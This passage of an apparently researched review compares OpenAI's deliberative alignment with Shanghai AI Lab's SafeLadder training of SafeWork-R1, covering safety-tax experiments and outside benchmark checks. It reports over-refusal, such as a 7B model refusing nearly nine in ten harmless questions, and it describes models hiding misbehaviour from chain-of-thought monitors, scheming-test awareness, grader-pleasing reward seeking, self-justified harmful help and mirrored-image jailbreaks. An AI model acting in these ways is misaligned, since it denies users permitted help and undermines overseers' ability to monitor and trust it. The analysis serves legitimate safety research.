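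OpenAI's own models did most of this scoring, so the researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 requests. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence for the change because the rest of the training stayed the same. Shanghai AI Lab does not report a similar comparison in which only SafeLadder's safety rewards differ.

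### The padlocked shed under both methods

In OpenAI's current approach, a training example about the padlocked shed would start with a prompt containing the request and the rules on wrongdoing. A reasoning model might write that the shed could belong to the user, that the rules allow general information but not detailed help with a break-in, and that a locksmith would solve an owner's problem. OpenAI would then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce both the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.

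SafeLadder instead relies on the safety verifier's labels, and no stage requires the model to learn a rule about locks. If traces in which the model asks whose shed it is tend to lead to better-scoring answers, M³-RL strengthens that habit.

The two methods also combine scores differently. The table uses invented helpfulness and safety scores. Its last column adds SafeLadder's rewards for visual focus and format, with every weight set to 1.

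| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product, as in safe completions | Sum, as in SafeLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a quiet way to defeat the lock | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Suggests a locksmith or a spare key | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The locksmith answer scores highest under both calculations, but the order of the other two answers differs. That order matters if the model has not yet produced the locksmith answer. Suppose it writes four break-in guides and four bare refusals. With the sum, the average score is 2.4, so each guide has an advantage of +0.1 and training makes guides more likely. With the product, the average is 0.15, so each guide has an advantage of −0.15 and training makes refusals more likely.

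A large enough weight on safety would correct the sum. But if the safety judge wrongly gives a good answer zero, the product is zero however helpful the answer is, so an overcautious judge could easily produce an overcautious model.

### Rules in words and rules in labels

SafeLadder does have a written standard: the laboratory wrote instructions defining the safety verifier's six labels and used them to train and test the verifier. But only the verifier receives these instructions. SafeWork-R1 can explain that forcing a lock may be a crime, but it has not learned a rule that it could cite if the user objected. A model trained by deliberative alignment can cite a rule, but it does so from memory and may get the rule wrong. A citation in its reasoning trace also does not prove that the rule determined the answer.

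Outsiders have different access to the two sets of norms. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a public-domain document about how its models should behave, but its safety training uses internal content policies, so readers know roughly what the rules are without having the exact text. For SafeWork-R1, readers can see the verifier's instructions on its model card. They can also download the verifier and check how it labels any answer they give it. This is a good way to find out how it treats a particular case, but nobody can determine its general policy by reading its seven billion parameters.

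Written rules are easier for a developer to revise than a trained verifier. Under OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity, the model refused requests that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so the model can now give a broad overview of car thieves' usual methods. To make a change like this, OpenAI rewrites the text, generates new examples and trains the model again. Shanghai AI Lab would have to relabel the affected answers and retrain its verifier before retraining the model. However, anyone with enough computing power can retrain SafeWork-R1, because its weights are public, while only OpenAI can retrain o1.

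Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment works well for getting a model to follow a content policy. He objects that it depends on somebody having written the right rules, and that a model judges the outputs during training, with people checking only afterwards. An early mistake could then grow as training continues. SafeLadder brings human judgement into training through its safety verifier, which learned from examples that people labelled. But its reinforcement learning can also amplify mistakes in those labels.

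A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised a harder problem for written rules by asking what a model should do when an action has only a small chance of breaking a rule, or when every available action breaks one. Labels have an advantage here because an annotator can accept one answer about the shed without stating a general principle. But the verifier then has to generalize from that decision to other cases, and when it does so incorrectly, there is no written rule to correct.

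Both laboratories build general ability first and add safety afterwards. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of careful reasoning about safety before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Shanghai AI Lab relies mostly on reinforcement learning to teach this reasoning. OpenAI does not say in its summary whether it also trained the model on general questions during safety training, as Shanghai AI Lab did in SafeWork-R1's mixed phase.

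Neither laboratory has published enough for others to repeat its work exactly. OpenAI explained its method and gave sample traces, but it did not release the rules, the training data, the judge or o1's weights. Shanghai AI Lab released models and verifiers and described its algorithms in detail, but not the reward weights or the full training data. Outsiders can therefore examine SafeWork-R1 much more closely than o1.

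### Whether the judge reads the trace

OpenAI's judge sees the traces when it filters examples for fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hides them from the judge, as explained by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses. The aim is to avoid rewarding traces that merely look good. Yuan and colleagues also hid the traces from the reward models for safe completions, where both models score only the request and the final answer.

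Suppose a judge lowers the score whenever a trace discusses how to defeat the padlock. The model can raise its score by no longer considering the break-in, or by considering it without writing it down. Both produce the same clean trace and earn the same reward. With enough of this training, a model can learn to misbehave without any sign of it in its trace, and anyone who later monitors the traces will miss the misbehavior.

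In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call monitoring imperfect but promising, and warn that developers' choices could make it less useful. Later evidence supports this warning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace.

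Hiding the trace during reinforcement learning gives only partial protection. By then, OpenAI has already fine-tuned the model on traces that the judge approved, so the model has learned what an approved trace looks like. The same parameters also produce the trace and the answer, so training pressure on one can change the other.

*SafeWork-R1* says the safety verifier can judge "with and without explicit reasoning traces". This probably means that the verifier can either read or ignore SafeWork-R1's trace, but it could also refer to reasoning that the verifier writes itself, as the value verifier does. The laboratory does not say which mode it used in M³-RL or in safe-and-efficient reinforcement learning.

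There is a case for letting the verifier read SafeWork-R1's traces, because anyone who runs the model can see them. OpenAI does not show users o1's raw traces, so dangerous material in them does less harm. Rewarding safe traces would make them less dangerous, but also less reliable as evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

The choice also affects how well words such as "Remember" and "Avoid" in a trace support the laboratory's claim of an "intrinsic safety mindset". They are weaker evidence if a verifier gave higher scores to traces that contained them. The laboratory could settle this by publishing the exact text it passed to each verifier at each stage.

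### Obeying a rule or pleasing a judge

Training can teach a model to consider how it will be judged, even if the judge never sees its reasoning trace. This matters most for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers would reject. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour, reported on using deliberative alignment to teach o3 and o4-mini rules against covert action. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

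Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a way to tell the two motives apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one of two coding styles and the developer preferred the other. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured

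grader gap = share of the first style when the grader prefers it − share when the developer prefers it.

If the copies used that style in 80% and 30% of their answers, for example, the gap would be 50 points, and the model would be following the grader much more than the developer. Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, and the gap tended to grow over training. They also tested honesty with a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

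These versions of o3 were trained for capability and had received no safety training, so the results do not measure the effects of deliberative alignment. The results are still a reason to run the same test on models trained by either method. A model might refuse to explain the break-in because somebody could get robbed, or because it expects the verifier to give the explanation a low score. Its answers would look the same under either motive until it believed nobody was grading it.

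### The contrast with learning human preferences

In its abstract, the laboratory contrasts SafeLadder with methods that "simply learn human preferences", such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

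SafeLadder's safety training conveys human preferences to SafeWork-R1 in much the same way as RLHF. People label answers, the safety verifier learns to predict the labels, and SafeWork-R1 learns to score well with the verifier. The value verifier also learned from labelled examples.

SafeWork-R1's annotators sorted answers into defined categories instead of picking the one they preferred, which should make the labels more consistent. Programs supply some of the other rewards, such as those for correct answers to general questions in the third stage. Writing a reasoning trace may also help SafeWork-R1 detect dangers it would otherwise miss, but a developer could combine training in reasoning with an ordinary RLHF reward model.

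OpenAI classifies the methods differently, grouping RLHF with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers by written principles. It does so because both methods use their standards only to produce labels and never give them to the model being trained. By that criterion, SafeLadder belongs with RLHF. Deliberative alignment also depends on human preferences, since people at OpenAI decided what the rules should be, but it conveys those preferences as text as well as through scores.

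Whether the text makes a model safer is still an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to train the same base model by each method, with the same amount of safety data, and test both versions on kinds of request absent from their training data. Shanghai AI Lab's published comparisons do not help much, because the only OpenAI models in its tables are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not part of the o-series. The tables omit o3, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment and released three months before the SafeWork-R1 report.

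## Experiments by other groups on whether safety training costs ability

Four months before the SafeWork-R1 report, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests could make them much worse at mathematics and science. The name adapts "alignment tax", a term that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Shanghai AI Lab doesn't report results for a version of SafeWork-R1 trained without safety data, so it can't rule out a similar loss. Other groups have tested the question more directly on other models, with conflicting results.

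### What short refusals did to a reasoning model

Huang and colleagues took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all made from the same Qwen model, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful questions for five passes. They tried two kinds of response. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, every response consists of the same short thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the responses include long reasoning traces. The table shows the results for their main model, s1.1-32B. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully.

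| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse than Qwen was before it was trained to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. The training was otherwise the same, so DirectRefusal's short, fixed thought probably caused most of its larger loss. A model trained on one brief thought thousands of times may well also cut short its reasoning on other tasks, such as geometry problems.

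Of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal but only 1.0, or two questions in 198, after SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's traces, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text does less damage. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points after SafeChain and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. This conclusion is broad, given that their evidence comes only from supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions.

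### Smaller losses with reasoned refusals

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used much more safety data and found much smaller losses. They gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful requests, told it to refuse once its reasoning had identified a clear risk, and kept 15,000 of the resulting traces. They then used these traces to fine-tune five smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

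The published average for ability rose or barely changed at every model size, but it includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which all five models gained between 3 and 8 points. The table excludes TruthfulQA and averages the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and programming. The last two columns give the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that each model fully refused.

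| Parameters | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.8 | 38.8 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| 7 billion | 59.5 | 58.5 | 8.4 | 88.8 |
| 8 billion | 55.4 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.0 | 69.1 | 4.8 | 23.6 |
| 32 billion | 71.0 | 69.9 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Four of the five models lost only 0.8 to 2 points in reasoning. But after training, the 7B model refused almost nine in ten harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues include this result in what they call "a slight increase". Mathematics and programming tests can't detect this failure because their questions don't sound dangerous.

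In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five DeepSeek models on only 1,000 examples. To make the examples, they had DeepSeek-R1 reason about harmful requests using a written safety policy, much as in deliberative alignment, and used GPT-4o's scores to choose which traces to keep. Fine-tuning raised the models' safety scores by 40 points on average and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1. The 7B model's reasoning score fell by 3.0 points, while the 32B model's rose by 1.3.

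Removing the reasoning traces from STAR-1 and keeping only the answers lowered the safety scores of three of these models by 18.5 points on average. For a reasoning model, then, the reasoning in the safety data improves safety as well as protecting ability.

Cao and colleagues used ReSA, a dataset of 80,426 examples, for the models with three judges described earlier. It trains a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against a safety policy, and then either answer or refuse. The base models were two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively after supervised fine-tuning, and by 4.3 and 2.0 points in the reinforcement-learning versions. Cao and colleagues describe this as maintaining general ability, though the 4.3-point loss is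 larger than most in *RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1*. However, over-refusal decreased. More than half of ReSA's requests are harmless, including many written to look like jailbreaks.

Other groups teach safety reasoning through preference pairs, which show the model a better and a worse response to the same request. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies STAIR and *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, as methods of this kind. When Cao and colleagues tested a STAIR version of the Llama model, its ability score was only half a point lower, but it accepted 77% of harmless requests, down from 93%.

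### Fifty safety examples mixed into reasoning training

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, ran a small-scale version of the comparison that Shanghai AI Lab's report lacks. They started with s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had become unsafe through fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples in mathematics and science. It gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests in StrongREJECT. Its reasoning often identified a request as harmful and then included a justification for helping. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, it produced the justification that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

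Yong and Bach repeated the Qwen model's training with 50 of STAR-1's safety examples mixed in. Harmful answers fell to 4.9%, and scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 did not drop. The same method reduced harmful answers from 81.7% to 8.1% in a Llama model. It worked less well against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where the Qwen version still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time.

Both versions of the Qwen model were trained on the same reasoning examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safety data. It is strong evidence that a small amount of safety training need not reduce ability. But the safety data had only 50 examples, far fewer than SafeWork-R1's safety training used, and taught the model nothing about images.

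### Models that handle images

The closest comparisons with SafeWork-R1 use models that accept images. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 selected examples to train a model to reflect on and correct its own reasoning. Its developers report strong safety and competitive helpfulness. *Think in Safety* (2025) fine-tunes models on safety traces written by a stronger teacher model.

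In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared both with their own method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of SafeWork-R1's smallest sister model. Their method makes the model reason in labelled steps, which they call virtual tools, for checking what is in the picture, working out the user's intention and deciding how to respond. They trained the model on about 31,000 examples, mixing safety questions with general reasoning tasks, in three stages: imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

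In the table, the ability average covers five tests, including MathVista and MMMU. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini gave the top score for safety and for helpfulness.

| Training | MathVista | MMMU | Ability average | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| VLGuard (imitation, no traces) | 52.7 | 30.4 | 52.0 | 68.7 | 8.4 |
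| SPA-VL (preference pairs) | 64.0 | 50.3 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Think in Safety (imitation, teacher's traces) | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 81.0 | 61.5 |
| SaFeR-VLM (reinforcement learning) | 63.9 | 51.3 | 61.1 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| SaFeR-ToolKit | 65.2 | 49.9 | 66.8 | 86.3 | 80.8 |

The rival methods lost between 2.8 and 14.4 points of ability, while SaFeR-ToolKit gained 0.4. On the 3B version of the base model, the rivals lost between 3.4 and 10.5 points and SaFeR-ToolKit gained 0.5. SaFeR-ToolKit lowered the 7B model's scores on both MathVista and MMMU, but made up for this with gains on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, and POPE, which tests whether a model sees objects that aren't there. More than half of SaFeR-VLM's total loss came from a 16.2-point drop on MM-Vet, so its result is less bad than it looks.

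In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters who writes the safety traces. They had the model being trained write new responses to the requests from Think in Safety. For harmful requests, one set of prompts guided the model's reasoning and another guided its final answer. For harmless requests, the model answered as it normally would. They then fine-tuned the model on its own responses, using the same settings as for the teacher's responses.

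They tested two image models that could already reason, LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. The averages they published show little loss of ability for most methods, but this is partly due to VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the photograph, so a model that declines more often may score higher. The ability average in the next table therefore covers only the other four tests. The over-refusal figure is the average for two sets of harmless requests with images.

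| Training | LLaVA-CoT: ability | LLaVA-CoT: over-refusal | R1-OneVision: ability | R1-OneVision: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 30.7 | 68.0 | 33.4 |
| VLGuard | 59.8 | 93.2 | 66.9 | 85.2 |
| MSR-Align | 58.2 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Think in Safety | 61.5 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 69.5 |
| The model's own traces | 65.5 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 58.7 |

Training on Think in Safety's teacher-written traces lowered the two models' scores by 4.8 and 8.6 points, while training on traces the models wrote themselves lowered each score by less than one point. Both kinds of training reduced the jailbreak success rate from around 60% to below 3%. This is the best evidence in these studies that teacher-written traces are a cause of the safety tax. It also casts doubt on the claim in *MSR-Align* (2025), which also uses teacher-written traces, that its safety training does not reduce general reasoning.

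Over-refusal remained a serious problem even when models were trained on their own traces. In one example, the picture shows a basketball game and the user asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. The Think in Safety version of LLaVA-CoT recognised the game but refused to answer because of the word's other meaning. The version trained on its own traces answered correctly, but it still refused 55.9% of the harmless requests overall.

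### Why the results conflict

The format of the safety data seems to make the biggest difference. Both DirectRefusal and VLGuard train models to respond without real reasoning, and they produced the largest losses in ability in their respective studies of s1.1-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, may also matter. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times RealSafe-R1's and five times STAR-1's.

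Mixing in general questions helps too. Sun and colleagues tested this in SAVeR², which starts with brief fine-tuning on safety reasoning and then uses reinforcement learning on safety and general questions together. At each update, training computes a direction in which to move the parameters for safety, s, and another for reasoning, r. If the two conflict, their dot product s·r is negative, and SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

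new s = s − (s·r / r·r) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.5, 1), then s·r is −0.5 and the new safety direction is (0, 1). The safety update still moves the model just as far along the second coordinate, but it no longer moves the model against the reasoning direction r.

Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining loss of ability is limited by terms that shrink with the square of the step size. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning question used in training, so a model could still get worse at something else. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

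| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without general questions | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Without removing conflicts | 90.6 | 32.5 |

Adding general questions raised scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.6 in programming. But with the full method, the model still scored six points lower in programming than before, so the abstract's claim that SAVeR² is "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too strong. Across five tests, the average score changed by +1.5 points for the 1.5B model, −0.7 for the 7B model and +0.5 for the 14B model.

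The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning explains less. Cao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version lost more ability than their fine-tuned version for Llama, but slightly less for Qwen. SaFeR-VLM used reinforcement learning and still lost over five points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Sun and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek model using ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward, it lost 3.8 points. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, an approach that Yousaf and colleagues' results support, but the reward can still push those responses away from good reasoning.

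Over-refusal depends more on which requests the training includes. RealSafe-R1 was trained only on requests it should refuse, and its refusals of harmless questions rose sharply while its reasoning held up. Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to STAR-1, which raised acceptance of harmless requests from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0 to 90.3. Reasoning improved by about a point. In SAVeR², adding harmless requests reduced safety by about three points and cut over-refusal from 47.7% to 22.3%, still well above the original DeepSeek model's 4.7%.

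Some of the disagreement also comes from who did the testing. Wang and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered the 14B DeepSeek model's score by 1.4 points, while Sun and colleagues, who used a slightly different set of tests, found a drop of 4.7 points. Developers may choose settings that suit their own method and have little reason to look for the best settings for a rival's.

### What this makes likely about SafeWork-R1

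These experiments make it less likely that safety training caused a large hidden loss of ability in SafeWork-R1. In M³-RL, the model learned from its own answers, wrote out its reasoning and kept practising general questions during safety training. All three features were associated with smaller losses in other groups' experiments. SAVeR² and SaFeR-ToolKit, which also mixed in general questions, changed average ability by less than two points in either direction. SafeWork-R1's published gain of 7.7 points could easily hide a loss of that size.

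It also seems unlikely that safety training produced much of that gain. No text model's reasoning average rose by more than 1.5 points after safety training, and the model that gained the most had also trained on general questions. Yong and Bach report that reasoning scores held steady when they added safety data, which is a weaker result than the laboratory's claim that safety and ability improve each other. These findings fit the explanation that SafeWork-R1's extra ability came from distilled traces and general training.

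Yong and Bach found that several models, including one trained from Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning alone, became much less safe after training on harmless mathematics or programming. This gives some support to the laboratory's decision to train reasoning before safety. It also strengthens the worry that SafeLadder's last stage undid some of the safety training.

Xu and colleagues' tests also partly address the doubt about low starting scores. They measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 51.1 on MMMU, close to Shanghai AI Lab's 49.6 and well below the 58.6 that Alibaba published. The laboratory's figure may therefore reflect ordinary differences in testing, and the reported rise to 55.9 for the smaller version of SafeWork-R1 is more believable as a result. That model also gained five points on MathVista, where every method in Xu and colleagues' comparison lowered the same base model's score. The laboratory's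 distilled reasoning traces could explain the difference.

Over-refusal with images is still a concern. SafeWork-R1 refused only 2 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, but those questions are text only, and a model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that include images. The safe half of MSSBench tests such requests, but the laboratory publishes only a combined score for both halves.

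These experiments do not replace a test of SafeWork-R1 itself. Huang, Zhang and Wang and their colleagues published before the model existed, and the main comparisons in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, *SAVeR²* and *Safe in Its Own Words*, all from 2026, do not include it or any of its sister models.

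## What has been checked from outside

The laboratory has published SafeWork-R1's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can test it. A search of preprints and web pages for the names of the models and verifiers, up to early December 2026, found no tests by independent groups. It found only two papers with new scores for the models or verifiers, both co-written by people who had worked on SafeWork-R1. The search could easily have missed an independent test reported as a single row in a large benchmark table.

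### What the laboratory has released

The Hugging Face listing for *SafeWork-R1* links to seven models, which matches the total of four main models and three verifiers. AI45Research's *SafeWork-RM-Knowledge-72B* has the same Apache 2.0 licence as the others, so people can use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. The model cards for the main model and the 7B model don't include release dates.

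The safety verifier that AI45Research uploaded is 16.6 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. The smallest sister model, described in AI45Research's *SafeWork-R1-Qwen2.5VL-7B*, is about the same size and takes the least computing power to test. At the same numerical precision, the main model needs about 145 gigabytes and therefore at least two large data-centre processors.

The listing links to no datasets, so the laboratory seems to have kept its training data and its own test sets private. Outsiders can test how the finished models behave, and the open framework LightRFT includes CPGD, but without the data and the reward weights they cannot check whether SafeLadder would produce similar models again.

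### The main model with a different judge

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the released 72-billion-parameter model as a reference point for their own method, which monitors a model as it writes and switches on a small safety add-on when the next words look likely to be unsafe. Three of the researchers had also worked on SafeWork-R1, so this isn't an independent test, but they were presenting a different method and had no obvious reason to flatter the older model. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which played no part in SafeWork-R1's training, as the judge.

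The table compares SafeWork-R1 with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model with an eighth as many parameters. SPA-VL and HADES contain harmful requests with images, and AdvBench contains harmful text requests. Higher scores are safer.

| Test | SafeWork-R1 | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B with SafeRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 97.4 | 95.5 | 99.3 |
| AdvBench | 95.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| HADES | 97.9 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
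| XSTest, harmless and harmful | 92.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| MSSBench | 67.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| Average | 90.1 | 86.6 | 88.9 |

SafeWork-R1 has the best average of the models Ma and colleagues tested, but only because of its MSSBench score. On the other four tests it averages 95.7, against 95.1 for the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B and 96.1 for Qwen3.5-4B, an unmodified model half that size. It also complied with more of AdvBench's plain harmful requests than either Qwen model. So by 2026, small general-purpose models could refuse obviously harmful requests about as well as SafeWork-R1.

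In MSSBench, the model has to work out from a picture whether an activity is safe. SafeWork-R1 scored 67.7, the highest in the comparison but 7.1 points below the 74.8 that the laboratory reported on the same part of the test. Ma and colleagues did not run the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the gain from training is uncertain. Their four unmodified models all scored between 52 and 54, and the laboratory had measured Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 53.8. If the base model would also score about 53 with the new judge, SafeLadder's gain on this test is still substantial, at about 15 points instead of the laboratory's 21.

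The laboratory's XSTest score of 99.2 can't be compared directly with Ma and colleagues' 92.2, because the first covers only the 250 harmless questions and the second also includes the 200 harmful ones. A score of 92.2 means 35 failures in 450 questions. If SafeWork-R1 again refused only 2 harmless questions, it must have mishandled 33 of the harmful ones, or about one in six. If it handled all the harmful ones correctly, it must have refused 14% of the harmless ones. The actual split could be anywhere between these, but in every case the model did worse than the laboratory's near-perfect score suggests.

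Ma and colleagues also tested general ability with images. SafeWork-R1 averaged 65.0 on three benchmarks, and the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B averaged 67.9. The laboratory used none of these benchmarks, so the result can't confirm or contradict its claims. On one of them, MMBench, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with SafeRI scored 73.4 and the 9-billion-parameter one with SafeRI only 68.0, so differences of a few points are hard to trust.

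### The smallest sister model and a mirrored image

The other paper, *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), compared the 7B sister model with a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained by the paper's own method. It has closer ties to the laboratory, since four of its five researchers had worked on SafeWork-R1 and the team used SafeWork-R1's reinforcement-learning data and safety verifier.

Some of the later scores were probably copied from the laboratory's. The MSSBench and MM-SafetyBench scores for the sister model are identical to the laboratory's, as are three of the safety scores for its base model. The table shows all the later scores beside the laboratory's where the benchmark is the same.

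| Model and test | Laboratory's score | Later score | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWork-R1, MSSBench | 74.8 | 67.7 | Ma and colleagues |
| SafeWork-R1, XSTest | 99.2 (harmless only) | 92.2 (all questions) | Ma and colleagues |
| 7B sister model, SIUO | 84.2 | 77.4 | Weng and colleagues |
| 7B sister model, MSSBench | 65.1 | 65.1 | Weng and colleagues |
| 7B sister model, MM-SafetyBench | 88.3 | 88.3 | Weng and colleagues |

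The SIUO score fell by 6.8 points. It remains far above the base model's 30.8, so the large improvement on this test survives.

Weng and colleagues also measured the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 70.7 on MathVista, a test of ability, where the laboratory had reported 66.2. The laboratory's score for the sister model was 71.2, so if the higher starting score is right, the gain shrinks from 5 points to half a point. The comparison is only rough, because Weng and colleagues may have used different settings from the laboratory's and did not publish a new MathVista score for the sister model.

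Their most informative results come from two attacks that hide a harmful request in a picture. FigStep writes the request as text in an image. MML-Mirror also flips the image left to right, presents it as part of a game about a villain, and asks the model to fill in the villain's plans. The table shows the percentage of safe responses and the average response length in tokens. MSR-Align is the set of teacher-written safety traces, which Weng and colleagues used to fine-tune the same base model.

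| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FigStep: safe | FigStep: tokens | MML-Mirror: safe | MML-Mirror: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | 194 | 6.5 | 492 |
| SafeWork-R1's sister model | 93.2 | 629 | 12.5 | 846 |
| MSR-Align | 99.6 | 686 | 53.7 | 1,068 |
| Think-Reflect-Revise | 99.8 | 978 | 97.0 | 1,380 |

SafeLadder made the sister model much better at resisting FigStep but left it almost defenceless against the mirrored version. This is an example of mismatched generalisation, because the model can read mirrored text well enough to help but doesn't treat the request as dangerous. Commercial models also did badly, with GPT-4o giving safe responses to 1.9% of these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 15.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 40.0%. Weng and colleagues had an incentive to choose an attack that their method handles well, and the main SafeWork-R1 model might do better than this smaller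 one.

Think-Reflect-Revise makes the model answer, check its answer against a safety policy and then revise it. The user sees only the revision. For the training examples, GPT-5 drafted a policy for each kind of harm, and people reviewed the drafts. On MML-Mirror, which puts harmful requests in mirrored pictures, fewer than 40% of the model's first answers were safe, but more than 90% of its revised ones were. A harmful request may be easy to miss in a mirrored picture, but it is much easier to notice once the model has written out the harmful answer.

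Weng and colleagues found that 90.5% of responses to MML-Mirror were safe after only fine-tuning on reflective examples, compared with 59.5% after only reinforcement learning. This supports OpenAI's idea of teaching a model written rules, although it doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of a second attempt.

SafeLadder's third stage favours short reasoning. On both attacks, the sister model wrote less than the other two safety-trained versions and was also less safe. The models differ in other ways too, so brevity may not be the cause, but the results do not support the laboratory's view that saying less makes a model safer.

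### Repeated results and missing comparisons

Ding and colleagues report scores for a model called CoSMo-R1-DeepSeek-70B. It is almost certainly the laboratory's DeepSeek sister model under another name, because all ten scores reported for both are identical to one decimal place, so the results should not count as a third set. Ding and colleagues attribute the scores to the main reinforcement-learning stage, which suggests that the DeepSeek model's large safety gains did not depend on training for efficiency or search.

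Other groups have tested similar models without including SafeWork-R1. Gao and colleagues compared 19 reasoning models and name DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Gemini and Kimi among the model families. *SafeGRPO*, which presents another method of training image models by reinforcement learning, compares it with three rivals in its tables, none from the SafeWork-R1 project.

### How other models are tested

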